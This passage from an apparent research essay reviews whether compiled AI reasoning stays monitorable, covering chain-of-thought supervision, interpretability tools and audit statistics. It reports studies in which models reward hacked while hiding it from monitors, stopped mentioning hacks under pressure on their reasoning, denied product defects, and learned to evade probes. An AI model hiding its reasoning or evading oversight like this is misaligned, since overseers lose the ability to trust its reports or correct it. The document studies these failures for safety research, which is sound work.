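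This is the best answer to the second premise of the complaint about compiling, since it makes a network use at least part of a chosen procedure. The method requires knowing the right output after a swap, and nobody has a formula for how a transit recommendation should change if one of its subanswers were different. But a developer could get that output from the slow process by editing a subanswer in a stored transcript, letting H′ finish from there and using the result as the training target. Whether this would work for a large language model is an open question, and each edited transcript would need another run of the slow process.

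The constraint would also cover only the values the developer had chosen. X would have to use 41 as its halfway item, but it could still find 41 by any method. The more closely a developer ties X to H's steps, the less X can benefit from more efficient methods of its own.

### When rewards change the reasoning text

Rewarding written reasoning is much simpler to set up, and developers often have a suitable judge already. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning text. Developers could easily use that reviewer's verdicts as a training reward.

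The main objection to supervising a model's reasoning is that it can make the text less informative. Suppose a model sometimes reward hacks, meaning it gets a high score without doing the task properly, and its reasoning describes the hack. If training penalises such descriptions, the model can raise its score either by no longer hacking or by no longer describing the hack. When a hack earns a lot of reward, the second change may be easier to learn.

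Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes figures from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's thoughts were exposed to this kind of pressure. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. At the start of training, 11.2% of reward hacks went unmentioned in the reasoning, and by the end 36.4% did. Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less common. If hacks became 26% more frequent, unmentioned ones became about four times as frequent (36.4 × 1.26 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

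In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This makes it more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But the comparison is between two small runs, and the passage Cheng quotes doesn't describe how strongly the thoughts affected the reward.

The strength of the pressure seems to matter. OpenAI discovered that some language models it used as graders during reinforcement learning had accidentally had access to the chains of thought they were helping to score. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found no measurable effect of this access on the grader's rewards, and its general measure of monitorability stayed about the same over the affected stages of training.

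Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that the training probably did little damage. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. But the evidence can't exclude a narrower kind of damage. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its reward only in those cases, the model might stop mentioning it without any change in the general measure. Redwood Research puts the chance that training suppressed signs of misaligned goals or other worrying content at roughly 3%.

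The example involves 0.0015% of all attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Companies now do so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it can be more than researchers use in a typical experiment on monitorability. OpenAI ran experiments with more affected samples than any of its released models had, and the reasoning didn't change much. Redwood Research accepts this for the properties OpenAI measured but points out that rare admissions of bad intentions might disappear faster than those properties change.

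Distillation could pass such damage on. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, and Redwood Research warns that the new models may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Even if a developer kept every grader from seeing a new model's reasoning, the chain of thought could still reflect earlier training pressure on the old model.

### Rewarding only the output isn't safe either

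Even if developers reward only the output, as these results might suggest they should, the reasoning can still become uninformative. In Yan and Hewitt (2026), *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, this happened because the reward for the output was flawed.

The researchers trained three language models on three tasks, either with a reward that matched the instructions or with a flawed one that contradicted them. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the flawed reward was given only for exceeding it. In another, the model compared two responses that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, a coding task, the flawed reward was given for programs that passed some but not all of the tests. Models trained on the flawed rewards hacked in 87% of their attempts on average, compared with 5% for models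 trained on the matching rewards.

A second language model that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. Some models planned carefully to stay within the word limit and then wrote up to three times that length. On the coding problems, the reasoning sometimes shrank to almost nothing. Yan and Hewitt explain that the models reason mainly about what the prompt asks for, while training teaches them to do what earns reward.

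The flawed rewards were unusually perverse. A real coding test with gaps still mostly rewards working programs, so a model's reasoning would match its reward more often. But the basic problem applies to compiling deliberation into weights. Training changed what these models did without a matching change in what they wrote, so the new behaviour must have come from computation the text didn't describe.

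Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. A language model looked at attempts that had earned different rewards and guessed what the reward favoured. They added the most useful guess to the training prompts, and the models being trained began to write things like "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. This helps someone who wants to catch a faulty reward, but it is weaker evidence of faithful reasoning, because a model that mostly discusses its prompt may only have learned to repeat the added guess.

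### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reply in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that developers can train a model's reasoning safely if they choose a different target. Their method rewards a reasoning trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows, rather than for satisfying a monitor or avoiding certain words.

The measure is conditional mutual information, I(O; Z | Q). This is the amount by which reading the trace Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the question Q. To estimate it, the researchers sample n traces and outputs for each question. The reward for the i-th trace is

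rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [ log P(oᵢ | q, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | q, zₖ) ) ],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The first term measures how likely the output is after its own trace. The second measures how likely it is on average after any of the sampled traces.

Suppose there are two traces and the output is a single token, 17. If the model gives 17 a probability of 0.9 after the trace that produced it and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both, the reward is zero. A rationalisation therefore gets no reward when the model would have given the same output anyway. Useful working also gets no reward if every sampled trace leads to the same output, though real outputs are longer than one token and vary more.

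The method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of each question's traces, so training concentrates on the rest. A penalty limits how far the model can change which outputs follow a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could learn a private code in which familiar words predicted its output but had new meanings.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately damaged. The most relevant to compiling was a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to keep its reasoning short. Its median trace on a set of science questions fell from 681 tokens to 230, so the model was either omitting unnecessary text or doing more of its reasoning without writing it out. A language model then graded the traces for legibility and coverage, following Emmons and colleagues.

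| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On these figures, a developer can recover much of the lost explanation by adding a modest amount of text. Recovery was lowest in competition mathematics, where written working matters most. Accuracy there had dropped from 77.9% to 58.8% during compression and rose only to 64.2% after the repair.

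The percentages are probably rough. The compressed model's score on GPQA-Diamond is 3.480 out of 4 before the repair in the main text, but 3.465 after it in an appendix table. The two figures presumably come from different rounds of grading, since otherwise the repair would have lowered the score.

The other two models had learned to conceal bad behaviour. One was a small coding model trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. The other was a customer-service model that denied known product defects. Its habit of hiding its reasoning came from documents that described a monitor, not from direct pressure on its chain of thought.

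| Model | Misbehaviour, before → after | Share of it that the monitor caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% |
| Customer service | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% |

For the coding model, hacks that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the model hacking less often, since the monitor still missed more than half of the remaining hacks. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the hacks but also raised false alarms on 20.1% of the other attempts, compared with 3.9% with the penalty.

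In a swap experiment, the damaged coding model solved 12.0% of the problems when it continued from its own reasoning and 47.6% when it continued from the repaired model's reasoning. The second figure is almost the same as the repaired model's own 48.2%. The repair had therefore changed which reasoning the model wrote and left its way of turning reasoning into code largely intact. In this case, much of the computation clearly happened in the written text.

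The evidence is less clear for models that hadn't learned to hide anything. On three safety benchmarks, training for mutual information made two monitors between 3 and 11 percentage points better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a response would be safe. Anwar and colleagues also measured the share of traces with at least one passage that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B, that share rose from 37.4% to at most 41.9%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that there may have been no real change.

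A trace can also predict an output without explaining it. A reader who sees "I will recommend the cheaper design" can probably predict the recommendation but doesn't learn the reason for it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only for text that signals what a model will do, rather than a full account of its computation.

If a compiled model writes nothing, the objective has no trace to improve, and the mutual information is zero whatever happens in the weights. A developer could let the model write again and train it this way, as the partly compressed model shows, but the model would then have to generate some of the text that compiling had removed.

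## Whether interpretability can recover the reasoning

A developer can also study the compiled model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, without asking the model to explain its reasoning. Anyone who runs the model can record all of them. Working out what they mean is harder, and is the aim of interpretability research.

How much this helps depends on the developer's goal. A developer may want to detect a single property of a computation, such as whether a hint changed the answer. Reconstructing the derivation so that a person could check it is harder. For item 5, a detector might show that X's activations contain the number 41. A reconstruction would have to establish whether X went from 5 to 41 to 17 or counted nine places around the loop, with evidence that X used those steps and didn't just have the numbers available. Detection can replace the warning a written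 trace gives when a model plans to cheat, but replacing the trace as an argument that someone can check requires reconstruction.

### From probes to circuits

A probe is the simplest tool. If h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, a basic probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b).

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. The developer fits w and b to examples where the answer is already known, so someone has to know what to look for. A probe that scores well shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it.

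The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies that matrix to activations from the middle of the computation and lists the tokens with the highest scores. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from COCONUT, which reasons in hidden states. The problem asks how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 ranked highest at successive points in the hidden reasoning, in the same order as in a written solution. But the list contains only single tokens, and the multiplication and addition signs rarely appear in it, so the reader has to guess which operations connect the numbers.

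A trained decoder is a second language model that produces whole phrases. It learns either to turn activations into text, as SIM-CoT's decoder does, or to answer questions about them. Researchers can train most decoders only on activations whose contents they already know.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this. Their autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and has to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average error,

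L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructed activation. The usual score is 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If L₀ is 1 and L is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this loss requires readable English. The two copies start by learning from summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text, and a penalty keeps the descriptions close to that style.

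Circuit analysis is the most ambitious method because it tries to trace how one intermediate result leads to the next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at Anthropic built a partial substitute for the model out of 30 million features, components that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, they graphed which features strengthened or weakened which others, then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did.

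### What a readable description proves

Natural language autoencoders come closest to recovering a readable trace from a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, and Anthropic has used them to examine models before release. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions of its activations indicated that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and circuit analysis supported this account.

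Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. They asked the model for an odd number while its instructions offered a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. In a similar experiment with a rhyming couplet, changing a planned "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

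The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. These findings concern claims about the input, which readers can check against the text, but they can't check claims about how the model reasoned in the same way.

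Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training target. A successful reconstruction means that the description contained enough information to pick out the right activation, but the description could still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a shelf mark is enough to find a book but doesn't describe its plot. They accept that the reward experiment connects the activation to the model's choice, but think it leaves open whether the activation encodes a belief about rewards, the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs.

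Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide evidence for the objection in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They made Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems immediately and had a judge check whether the description of its last activation mentioned a plausible technique. The descriptions improved on this test early in training and then got worse, even as the reconstructions kept improving. A verbaliser could also name a plausible technique by guessing from the type of problem, so the test may overstate how much it recovers from the activation.

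Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions of a model's activations could show if a wrong answer came from a misleading cue or an ordinary mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square marking the correct option, then one with the square on a wrong option. When the model answered that question wrongly, a judge used the description to decide whether the square had caused the error. The judge's scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then stayed flat, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method raised the scores. They suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done without the square, in which case a better verbaliser wouldn't help.

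### The closest test of a silent model

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written, hidden and absent reasoning in four versions of a Llama model with about one billion weights. One version answered at once, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in six hidden states, one using CODI and the other SIM-CoT. The tasks were arithmetic problems from GSM8K and common-sense multiple-choice questions from ECQA.

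The task was to detect when the model relied on a hint. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model answered each question with and without the hint. Here, the hint was a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. The model counted as relying on the hint if its answer matched the hint and differed from the answer it gave without one. All the hints were correct. Wrong hints would have made reliance too easy to detect, because a model that repeats an unlikely wrong answer has almost certainly copied it.

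The original models reacted to hints very differently. In mathematics, being told the right answer actually lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four models further to exploit hints, and saved versions along the way that did so to different degrees. The final versions had these accuracies:

| Model | Mathematics, no hint | Mathematics, hint | Questions, no hint | Questions, hint |
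|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 25.3% | 99.6% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Written reasoning | 59.5% | 98.6% | 63.2% | 95.5% |
| CODI | 54.4% | 94.5% | 65.8% | 96.3% |
| SIM-CoT | 54.5% | 93.4% | 63.4% | 98.8% |

Monitors then had to identify the cases where the model relied on the hint, using only the hinted run. Some monitors were language models that read all available text, including text recovered from the hidden states with the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder. Others were probes on the activations at the answer. Monitors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random case of reliance above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

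In mathematics, written reasoning made reliance on the hint easy to spot, because the model often calculated one number and then answered with another. The answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of cases where the model had relied on the hint and 4% of cases where it hadn't. In the common-sense questions, the comparable mismatch was an answer that the reasoning never mentioned, such as "living room" after a passage about bedrooms. This happened in 26% of cases with reliance and 7% without. Common-sense reasoning is loose enough for a model to find plausible support for the hinted option. Swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions forced a mismatch in every case of reliance and raised the text monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

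The next table gives scores on the original tasks and on two new datasets, SVAMP (another set of arithmetic problems) and SIQA (questions about social situations). The scores for the original tasks were calculated from the reported losses, so they may be off by 0.01.

| Model | What the monitor uses | GSM8K → SVAMP | ECQA → SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | activations | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
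| Written reasoning | text | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | activations | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | logit-lens text | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| CODI | activations | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | logit-lens text | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | decoder text | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | activations | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

Probes did best in most cases. In mathematics, a monitor that read logit-lens text from the hidden states did nearly as well as one that read written steps. On the common-sense questions, the recovered text added nothing. The logit lens produced mostly unreadable fragments, and SIM-CoT's decoder began every hidden step with "People". SIM-CoT was no easier to monitor than CODI on these tasks, even though it trains each hidden state to match a written step.

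The first row matters most for the complaint about compiling. The model in that row answered immediately, without written reasoning, yet a probe detected its reliance on hints about as well as in any other model. But the probe used mainly the answer token, so it detected that a hint had changed the answer but recovered none of the steps the model uses to solve problems on its own.

The labels also came from running every question with and without the hint. A developer who can do that when the model is in use doesn't need a probe. A probe would be useful when the developer can't, perhaps because nobody knows which part of the prompt acts as a hint, but it would then have to work on real hints after being trained on staged ones. The drop to 0.53 for SIM-CoT, which is close to guessing, suggests it might not.

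Ferreira and colleagues studied one small model, two hidden-reasoning methods and one kind of hint. The models relied on hints because the researchers had trained them to, and copying a suggested answer is much simpler than most behaviour a developer would want to detect. The common-sense results may be weak evidence about hidden reasoning, because other researchers have found that models can answer such questions just as well after their hidden states are removed.

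### Derivations that researchers have recovered

Researchers have traced some single-pass computations in much more detail. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to multiply two four-digit numbers through stepwise internalisation. They report that it got every product right, while the same network trained on answers alone got fewer than 1% right.

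To describe what the network computes, number the digits of the two factors from the right, a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, and let rₖ be the amount carried out of column k. The running value in column k is

vₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁.

The last digit of vₖ is the digit to write, and the rest is the carry. For 12 × 34:

| Column | Digit products | Carried in | Running value | Digit | Carried out |
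|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Heads are the parts of a transformer that fetch information from other positions in the text. In the network's first layer, each head combines one pair of digits and stores the result at an earlier position. Before the network produces a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collect the stored results for that digit's column. A probe could estimate the running value much more accurately in this network than in the one that had failed to learn. The researchers also trained a network to predict the running value as an extra task, and it learned to multiply perfectly without seeing written steps. This is good evidence that the running value was what the failed network lacked.

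The procedure that Bai and colleagues describe doesn't require 48 or 360, the products in the written steps for 12 × 34. So this compiled model seems to have replaced the steps it trained on with different ones, as the second premise allows, but a person can still follow the new steps. Finding them took a team of specialists, even though the network has only two layers with four heads each, the smallest in which the training worked. The team calls its account partial and isn't certain where the network gets one of the minor products.

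Large language models also leave recognisable intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

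In the same study, the researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

A developer can't rely on asking a compiled model how it reached an answer. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes a test of this with two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers trained the models to do several tasks in a single pass, including an invented board game in which a piece can capture only from certain squares. The models learned to play but made up rules when asked to explain their moves. In another task, the models had to look up two numbers and add them. They often stated this rule correctly,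 but they had guessed it about as often before any training. The training was narrow and damaged the models' ability to discuss some of the tasks at all, so broader training might produce better explanations.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero is a more natural case of compiled deliberation. Like AlphaZero, it compiles a slow search into a network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies this network without the search, so that it picks a move in one pass through 15 layers. The paper examines whether the network still considers later moves or relies entirely on patterns in the current position.

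In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. To test whether the network takes the rook move into account when choosing the knight move, the researchers used activation patching. They made a small change to the position that ruined the winning line, ran the network on the altered position, and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original position. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square of the player's second move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's square and the altered square, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

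They also found a head that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. The head contains 4,096 numbers that control what passes between squares. Setting one of them to zero cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's best second move correctly 92% of the time.

This establishes that the network looks ahead in some positions, but it isn't a record of the network's deliberation. A written search would list the moves considered, their estimated values and the reasons for rejecting them. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the network's algorithm, and they selected puzzles that it solved but a weaker network didn't. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep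 and along several lines of play, though the look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

Finding an algorithm inside a network also doesn't guarantee that it determines the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network finds the right move partway through its computation but outputs a different one. It concludes that the network still looks ahead in these puzzles, but that learned habits override the look-ahead. Someone who read only the look-ahead would therefore predict the wrong move.

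Models that reason in hidden states are easier to study because each state replaces text the model would otherwise have written. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues used activation patching to show that CODI's hidden states can store intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested CODI and COCONUT more broadly, first by cutting the hidden reasoning short. On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers with no hidden states. COCONUT's answers to these puzzles therefore rarely depend on its hidden states, even though it may appear to keep several branches of a puzzle open in them.

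On GSM8K problems, the models did need their hidden states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-scoring logit-lens tokens at each state for a complete set of correct steps. They found such a set for 65% to 93% of the problems answered correctly, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of those answered incorrectly. Steps taken from other problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, so the matches are unlikely to be chance. The high rates depend on letting the search also use numbers from the question. When it could not, the rates for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because those models stored results but not the numbers used to calculate them.

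A second method works without being given the correct steps. It starts with a possible calculation that could have produced a number in the hidden states, changes one of the inputs in the question, and checks whether the hidden number changes as predicted. Under the strictest version of this check, the method recovered a full derivation for 67% of a small COCONUT model's correct answers. This is close to what would be impossible if the third premise were true. But the problems need only a few steps of arithmetic, and both models had learned from written solutions, which may be why their hidden states resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that learn hidden reasoning in some other way may be much harder to read. They also don't claim to have shown that the models use the recovered steps.

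### What an amplified overseer would have to know

Under informed oversight, the amplified system, rather than an unaided person, has to understand the compiled model. Christiano later made this requirement more precise and called it universality. Roughly, the overseer should know at least the information in the model that affects its behaviour. For example, if the network contains good evidence that a transit design will fail, the overseer should expect it to fail.

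This standard differs from being able to read a derivation. Suppose X reaches 17 by using the fact that item 5's loop has eleven items. H's transcript contains 41 and 17 but doesn't give the loop's length, so an overseer with a perfect record of the slow process would still lack a fact that X uses. The overseer doesn't have to find this fact in X's activations, though, because it could follow the loop and count the items.

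In 2020, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed combining the two approaches by giving the amplified overseer interpretability tools, so that it could inspect the model during training as well as judge its answers. Circuit analysis takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt. Amplification suits it because much of that effort goes into small questions, such as what a particular feature responds to, and copies of a model could answer these in parallel.

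Some recent results are encouraging for Hubinger's idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with a natural language autoencoder found the cause of the misalignment more often than those without one. Bazzani and Mossing tested for knowledge that a model has but can't state. Qwen3-8B was poor at naming a writer's native language from the text of an essay, but did better when it read descriptions of its own activations instead. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the essay alone, so for a property like this, using a stronger overseer worked better than reading the weaker model's internals.

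Universality is harder to meet than these successes suggest, because an overseer must be confident of having missed nothing important. A natural language autoencoder describes one layer at a time and leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. If a description doesn't mention deception, there may have been none, or the evidence may have been in another layer or in the unexplained part. In most of the successful reconstructions, researchers also knew roughly what to expect, whether that was Texas, the best chess move or the rules of multiplication. A developer who compiles transit advice won't have a similar idea of what considerations a better-than-human planner might use.

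Using the tools during training could also teach X to evade them. If training penalises X whenever a probe detects a problem, X can lower the penalty by behaving better or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer responds. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which models learned to evade probes in this way. Developers face the same problem when they penalise admissions of cheating in written reasoning, except that nobody can notice the change by reading the activations. A developer would have to reserve some tools for independent checks, which would leave the overseer in Hubinger's proposal with fewer tools during training.

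## Checking the compiled model against the slow process

A developer who keeps the slow process can use it to audit the compiled model. The compiled model answers every question, the slow process also answers a random sample of them, and someone looks into any differences. The audit doesn't require a written trace from the compiled model or tools for reading its activations.

### What agreement shows

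If X and the slow process both answer 17, the developer has a transcript that supports the answer but doesn't know whether X reached it the same way, since many procedures lead to the same answers. A city choosing a transit design may need only a good argument for the recommendation, even if X reached it another way. But X's own procedure determines its answers to the questions that nobody audits.

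Agreement is weaker evidence if both answers contain the same mistake. This can easily happen in iterated amplification, because X supplies the slow process's subanswers. If X underestimates the cost of tunnels, it will probably do so both when it compares two designs directly and when H asks what the tunnel would cost. Both answers then favour the tunnel. Expanding that subanswer until it rests on actual construction bills would expose the mistake, and using a different model for the subquestions might also expose it.

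Disagreement can also be misleading, because the slow process may be the one that is wrong. On the last-letters task, where the compiled Llama model far outperformed the slow method, an audit would have flagged more than half of the compiled model's answers, nearly all of them correct. A slow process that uses random sampling can also give different answers to the same question, so a developer should first run it several times on the same questions to see how often that happens.

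### How many audits are enough

Suppose a bad answer is one that the slow process would contradict, and the compiled model gives bad answers at a rate p. The probability that n random audits find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean audits, the upper bound on the model's rate of bad answers is 0.001, or 1,000 in a million. If the rate were higher than about that, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time, but the developer can't rule out a rate of 1,000 in a million.

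| Audits, all clean | Bad answers still possible, per million |
|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 |

One disagreement raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

These figures don't count mistakes that the slow process shares. If only a fraction s of the compiled model's mistakes lead to a disagreement, the bound on its total mistake rate is 3/(sn). With s = 0.5, the 3,000 clean audits are consistent with up to 2,000 mistakes in a million. Developers will rarely know s, because measuring it requires an independent way to find the right answers.

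### Rare, costly and unfamiliar questions

Most audits in a random sample cover ordinary questions. Suppose 10,000 of a million transit questions concern safety, such as whether passengers could escape from a tunnel fire. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them. If all 30 answers were clean, the upper bound on the error rate for safety questions would still be about 10%, or 1,000 bad answers. If all 3,000 audits covered safety questions and found no errors, the bound would fall to about ten bad answers. The developer can target audits this way only if it can tell in advance which questions concern safety.

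If the model gives one disastrous answer in a million on average, an audit of 3,000 answers has a 0.3% chance of including one. Over a million answers, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The bound also applies only to questions like the ones in the sample. A model that always recommends the cheaper transit design could pass every audit while the cheaper design was always better. If energy prices then rose and the more expensive design became the better choice, the model's new error rate could not be inferred from those audits.

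How much this matters depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into judging a system's outputs well and avoiding catastrophes. Audits can work well if no single mistake does much harm. The developer adds each confirmed mistake to the training data and retrains, so when the questions change, errors rise only temporarily. But finding a mistake in an audit afterwards is too late if that mistake can do irreversible harm.

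Sampling a model's answers after it has given them has one advantage over testing it before release. The model can't behave well only when someone is checking, because when it answers, nobody has chosen which answers to check. It could still misbehave so rarely that the audits would probably miss it.

In early 2018, Christiano proposed actively searching for a model's catastrophic failures. In adversarial training, a second system looks for inputs on which the model would fail, and the developer trains the model on those inputs. The slow process can judge which answers count as failures. Christiano's goal covers only malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something harmful, and not ordinary incompetence. He thinks the approach is much more likely to work if the overseer is considerably smarter than the model, and amplification is supposed to provide such an overseer.

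The search never finds every failure. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and ten times as much searching would add only three or four. The world is far more varied than any training procedure, so it could easily produce the next failure.

Some dangerous inputs are also impossible to construct. For example, a model might turn harmful only when it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, the large number from the debate experiments. Nobody can write that input today, but an adversary could describe it, and an overseer could ask how the model would respond to anything that fits the description. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops this idea. The overseer needs good interpretability tools to predict the model's behaviour on an input that nobody can run.

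*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the basic method on a classifier meant to filter out any text in which someone gets injured. People searched for injuries that the classifier missed, some with the help of a software tool, and the researchers trained it on those examples. This roughly doubled the time people needed to find another failure, but it was far from guaranteeing that no failures remained.

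Besides interpretability tools, Christiano suggested verification, which means proving that a model behaves acceptably on every possible input. The slow process could define "acceptably", since it would have to run only during training. In principle, this would turn a slow, reliable system into a fast, reliable one. But it is very hard to prove things about large networks, and most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the definition, which a slow process can't provide.

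### When the slow process is wrong

All these methods use the slow process as the standard for a good answer. Stuart Armstrong questioned that standard in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018). Armstrong directs most of the criticism at amplification and has no real objection to distillation beyond the small errors it might introduce.

One objection is that a model is aligned only for certain tasks and a certain amount of power. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it can't control who sends or receives messages. After each round, a developer may be able to check that the new model behaves well on the previous model's tasks when limited to the previous model's choice of policies. But the new model will work on a new set of tasks with a wider choice of policies, and good behaviour in the old setting doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the new one. Audits have the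 same weakness because they sample tasks that the model already does.

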